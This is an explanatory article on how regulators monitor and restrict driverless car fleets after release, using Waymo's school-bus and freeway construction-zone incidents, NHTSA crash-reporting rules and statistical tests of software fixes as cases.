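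The IIHS sample contains 53 crashes involving Amazon's Zoox cars, 10 of them serious enough that someone might have called the police. Most Zoox cars in that period may have had a safety driver, and nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate without the mileage.

The Chinese operator Baidu reports about 150 million fully driverless miles, but American reporting rules do not cover its crashes in China, and the mileage alone does not give a crash rate. At the average rate in Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 30 serious-injury crashes over that distance, enough for a comparison to reveal a large difference in either direction. To make that comparison possible, Baidu would have to publish every crash above a stated severity and the miles driven in each city, and someone would have to work out the human crash rate on the same streets.

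## Watching the system after release and restricting it

Crash data take months to build up, and they leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. Over the past year, Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes without a reported injury. Whoever oversees a fleet needs to find such faults before someone is hurt, decide how far to restrict the cars, and judge when a fix has worked.

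### Sources of warning

| Event | Who usually learns of it | What can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The operator, which must report many crashes to NHTSA | Minor crashes |
| Near miss | The operator, from the car's recordings | Anything the operator does not search for |
| Traffic violation | Police, or cameras on school buses | Violations where nobody is watching |
| Request for remote assistance | The operator | Wrong answers from staff, unless someone checks them |
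| Complaint or video | NHTSA, journalists, other road users | Errors that look like ordinary driving |

Near misses are especially useful for studying a rare fault, because they are much more common than crashes. But the operator decides what counts as a near miss, so changing the definition can make the system appear safer. A drop in requests for remote assistance is just as ambiguous. The software may have improved, or engineers may have made the car less likely to send a request.

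### What American crash reports leave out

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named companies to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The current version took effect in June 2025. The table follows the description in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026).

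| Event | Automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) | Supervised system (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Lesser damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | Report the following month | No report |
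| Another vehicle hits the automated car, with less damage than that | No report | No report |
| Near miss or traffic violation without an impact | No report | No report |

Before the 2025 change, companies also had to report tow-away crashes of supervised cars, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that they had to report even slight bumps to driverless cars. AAMVA, an association of motor-vehicle administrators, objected that an automated car may get hit because it failed to detect an approaching vehicle and move away. NHTSA replied that companies must still report severe crashes of this kind, and that minor ones rarely help its investigations. But if a new software version brakes for objects that aren't there, and other drivers gently rear-end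 the cars, most of those crashes now leave no federal record, so the change hides this perception problem.

NHTSA declined to add near misses to the order's reporting requirements because reporting them would burden the companies. It describes the order as an early warning of defects, and it also relies on complaints and news reports. A company that finds a safety defect must report it even if no crash has occurred.

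The public sees less crash data than NHTSA does. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* allows companies to ask the agency to withhold the description of a crash, the software version, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. An outsider would need these details to work out whether an update had caused a crash. Crash counts for supervised cars are also hard to compare, because a manufacturer whose cars transmit little data may never hear about a crash, while one with better data reports more of them.

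### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for such a bus and then drove past it. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring and later traced it to a software release dated 20 August, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

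The cars recognised the buses, since they were stopping for them. But they also had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. This feature caused no such trouble until the August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a Waymo car drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. Because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened. Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month. The company installed a fix on every car between 5 and 17 November, then filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

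The cars kept illegally passing school buses. The Austin school district, which has cameras on all its buses, recorded violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing the total since August to 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's count had reached nine by late January.

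In November the Austin school district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when buses carry pupils. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test in a car park. The district's transport director said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that two or three more violations followed.

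At least one of the later passes had a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. The November fix could not have prevented the Waymo car's pass, because the car did stop and the agent made the mistake.

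Some of the earlier passes may also have had another cause. Atlanta's count of them began in May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), but Waymo did not deploy the faulty release widely until mid-September.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether Waymo's fix was adequate. It said most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo answered that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", as Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports.

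Neither statement shows whether the cars now behave properly. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete. Suppose NHTSA counted 40 incidents in those weeks and 60 over the next 27 school weeks. Most incidents would have come after the fix, but the weekly number would have halved, so the fix would have helped without eliminating the problem. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA keeps the real totals confidential, so outsiders cannot do this calculation.

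Waymo's statement is encouraging, since it covers parts of two school years. But a car gets a citation only if a camera or an officer records the violation and someone decides to issue a fine. Waymo can find illegal passes in its own data, as it did in September 2025. It could publish how many stopped buses its cars have met since March and how many they passed.

### Construction zones on freeways

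The incidents that led to California's freeway ban began only months after Waymo started carrying passengers on freeways. The entries up to June come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it improves its handling of closures |
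| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes | Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
| June | Waymo recalls 3,871 vehicles | It updates all of them by 29 June |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame | – |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 | Officers block it with their cars |
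| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways | Waymo pauses freeway rides in every market |

Waymo said that in the May incidents the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better perception would fix only the first problem. The June update therefore changed both how the software recognises construction zones and how it weighs them against other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help.

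Waymo's filing says freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) says it started in Phoenix on 29 July. The June date may refer to driving without public passengers. Either way, cars with the new software were entering closed lanes again within about four months.

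The update may not have covered the Interstate 280 incident. It improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, but on Interstate 280 the police were holding traffic back so that someone could clear debris. In a letter of 8 July, NHTSA had also warned developers of driverless cars about a clear pattern of interference with emergency crews, including cars that failed to respond to flares, flashing lights and cones, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

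On 28 April, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that let it restrict part of a driverless fleet's operation, according to Freedom Bunker. California could therefore ban Waymo from freeways only, whereas the department had suspended Cruise's driverless permits altogether. The rules also let police cite a company for its cars' traffic violations.

The ban has no end date. Waymo must first provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. The department has named no failure rate the cars must meet. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

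### Few injuries and repeated violations

Waymo answered criticism of its school bus violations by pointing to its low injury rate. The rate and the violations can both be real, because a fleet can drive well for millions of miles and badly in one uncommon situation. A low overall injury rate therefore does not predict how the cars will behave around school buses.

The injury rate is the better guide to the average harm from another month of driving on the same streets. It is little help in judging how safely the cars drive on freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its comparison with human drivers, or around school buses, because those encounters are such a small part of the driving.

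The lack of injuries in these violations is also weak evidence of safety. Austin and Atlanta had recorded 33 illegal passes by late January, with no child hurt. By the 3/n rule, the chance of hitting a child in each pass could still be as high as 9 percent. Children were visible in 7 of the 22 Austin passes recorded by early January, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*.

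Waymo argues in its recall filing that its cars could still detect pedestrians and avoid a collision while passing a bus. This probably makes an illegal pass by a Waymo less dangerous than one by a driver looking at a phone. But a bus can hide a child from the sensors until it is too late for the car to stop.

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child who ran into the road from behind a stopped vehicle near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. It also says an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

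That is a good reaction, but the car might have avoided the collision by approaching more slowly. A given braking force over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, in this case 17² − 6², or 253. At 15 mph the square is 225, so the same braking would have stopped the car before it reached her. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the agency's investigation into whether the car was cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the other children nearby.

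According to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, but accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet expanded. Similarly, if a fleet doubles and its failure rate around school buses stays the same, it will illegally pass twice as many stopped buses. Repeated violations are therefore a good reason to restrict a car in the situation where they occur, even when its injury rate is low, but a much weaker reason to take it off roads where it drives well.

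### One fault in every car

Human drivers received nearly all of the more than 7,000 violations Austin had issued for illegally passing school buses, and Waymo received 24. But about 98 percent of the people who received one in the autumn did not receive another, according to the district's assistant police chief. That comparison is a little unfair to Waymo because it treats a whole fleet as one driver, but it shows why fines work differently for a fleet. A fine can change one person's behaviour, while every car running the same software keeps the fault until engineers find the cause. Austin's tickets were $300 each, so 24 would have cost Waymo $7,200.

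A shared fault also produces failures in groups. Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May, and three entered the same closure on 5 November. Because the cars ran the same software, their mistakes were not independent, and another car sent there would probably have failed too.

Waymo could send a correction to its entire fleet in about two weeks, which nobody can do with human drivers. But a completed recall shows only that the company installed the software. The update may address only one of several causes, or work in the situations engineers tested and fail in others. It can also introduce a new fault, as the August 2025 release did.

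### Choosing a restriction

| Measure | Evidence that supports it | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the software while service continues | Engineers can reproduce the fault, know its cause, and expect little harm in the meantime | The cars keep failing if there is a second cause | School buses, 2025 |
| Narrow the operational design domain | Failures occur in places, times or weather that the operator can identify beforehand | It fails if the operator cannot predict those conditions | Freeways, 2026 |
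| Put a human driver back | The cause is unclear, and a person would have time to correct the error | Attention fades, as it did in Tempe | Waymo's current freeway tests |
| Stop the service | The fault could cause severe harm almost anywhere, or the company has withheld evidence | Passengers go back to human drivers | Cruise, 2023 |

A company can quickly narrow the domain where its cars drive because this doesn't require a finished fix. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. It was still developing the final remedy in May, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). But that month it had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News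 reports. A freeway ban is more reliable than a restriction on roads likely to flood, because a map shows where every freeway is.

The Austin school district's request would also have narrowed the domain, by keeping Waymo off the roads for just over eight hours each school day. Relying on the software fix was reasonable in November, when Waymo had found a cause and corrected it. By mid-December the cars had passed more school buses, and the evidence supported a restriction in those hours, or at least on streets with scheduled bus stops, until Waymo could explain the new cases.

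Stopping the whole service would have led to more injuries. From April to June 2026, Waymo's cars had about 134 fewer injury crashes than its benchmark predicts for human drivers over the same distance, or roughly ten a week. A stoppage would add fewer crashes than that, because the benchmark may be too high and human drivers would not repeat the miles the cars drove without passengers. Still, a regulator that can restrict freeway driving separately has good reason to let the cars keep operating on city streets.

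### Testing a fix before restoring permission

A regulator could require these steps before it lets the cars return:

1. **Reproduce the failures.** Engineers replay recordings of the known incidents. The old software should fail and the new software should not. If the old software passes, the replay is missing whatever caused the fault.
2. **Use incidents that did not guide the fix.** An independent examiner keeps some recordings back, then varies the position of cones, the lighting and the traffic. Success on the remaining recordings could mean only that engineers fitted the software to them.
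3. **Look for new errors.** Software that recognises every construction zone may also slow down for cones stacked on a lorry. The developer should report both kinds of error.
4. **Drive with a specialist at the wheel.** The examiner sets the pass mark beforehand and counts every time the specialist has to prevent a failure.
5. **Return in stages.** The cars start on a few roads, and the regulator decides in advance how many failures will end the trial.

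Suppose the developer claims that the car fails in at most 1 of every 1,000 encounters with a stopped school bus. By the 3/n rule, about 3,000 encounters without a failure would support the claim with 95 percent confidence. One failure raises the required total to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. The count should restart if the developer changes the relevant software.

Waymo's safety chief said in January that the company's cars handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week, so it could collect 3,000 quickly. But at 3,000 encounters a week, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about three illegal passes every week. Limiting them to one in a 36-week school year would require a rate of 1 in 108,000. Demonstrating that rate would take about 324,000 encounters without an illegal pass, or three school years. Counting encounters can quickly show that a fix has failed, but confidence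 that the remaining failures are rare enough must also come from understanding their cause.

The encounters also have to include the conditions that trigger the fault. If only 1 encounter in 50 leads the car to calculate that it is blocking the bus, 3,000 encounters test that situation just 60 times. The failure rate in that situation could still be 5 percent.

For construction zones, the regulator should count different closures as well as cars. If 100 cars pass each of 30 closures correctly, there are 3,000 successful passes, but the cars share their software, and all 100 cars at a given closure met the same cones. If each closure counts as one test, the software could still fail at up to about 10 percent of closures.

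Remote staff need testing together with the car. If the car refers one bus in five to them, and they wrongly tell it to go in one of every 200 answers, their mistakes alone cause one illegal pass per 1,000 encounters, which is the whole allowance.

Once the cars return, a limit on failures can help detect an inadequate fix early. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 encounters, four or more failures in the first 1,000 would happen only about 2 percent of the time, so a fourth failure within those encounters should end the trial. The trial should also end immediately if a car passes close to a crossing child even once.
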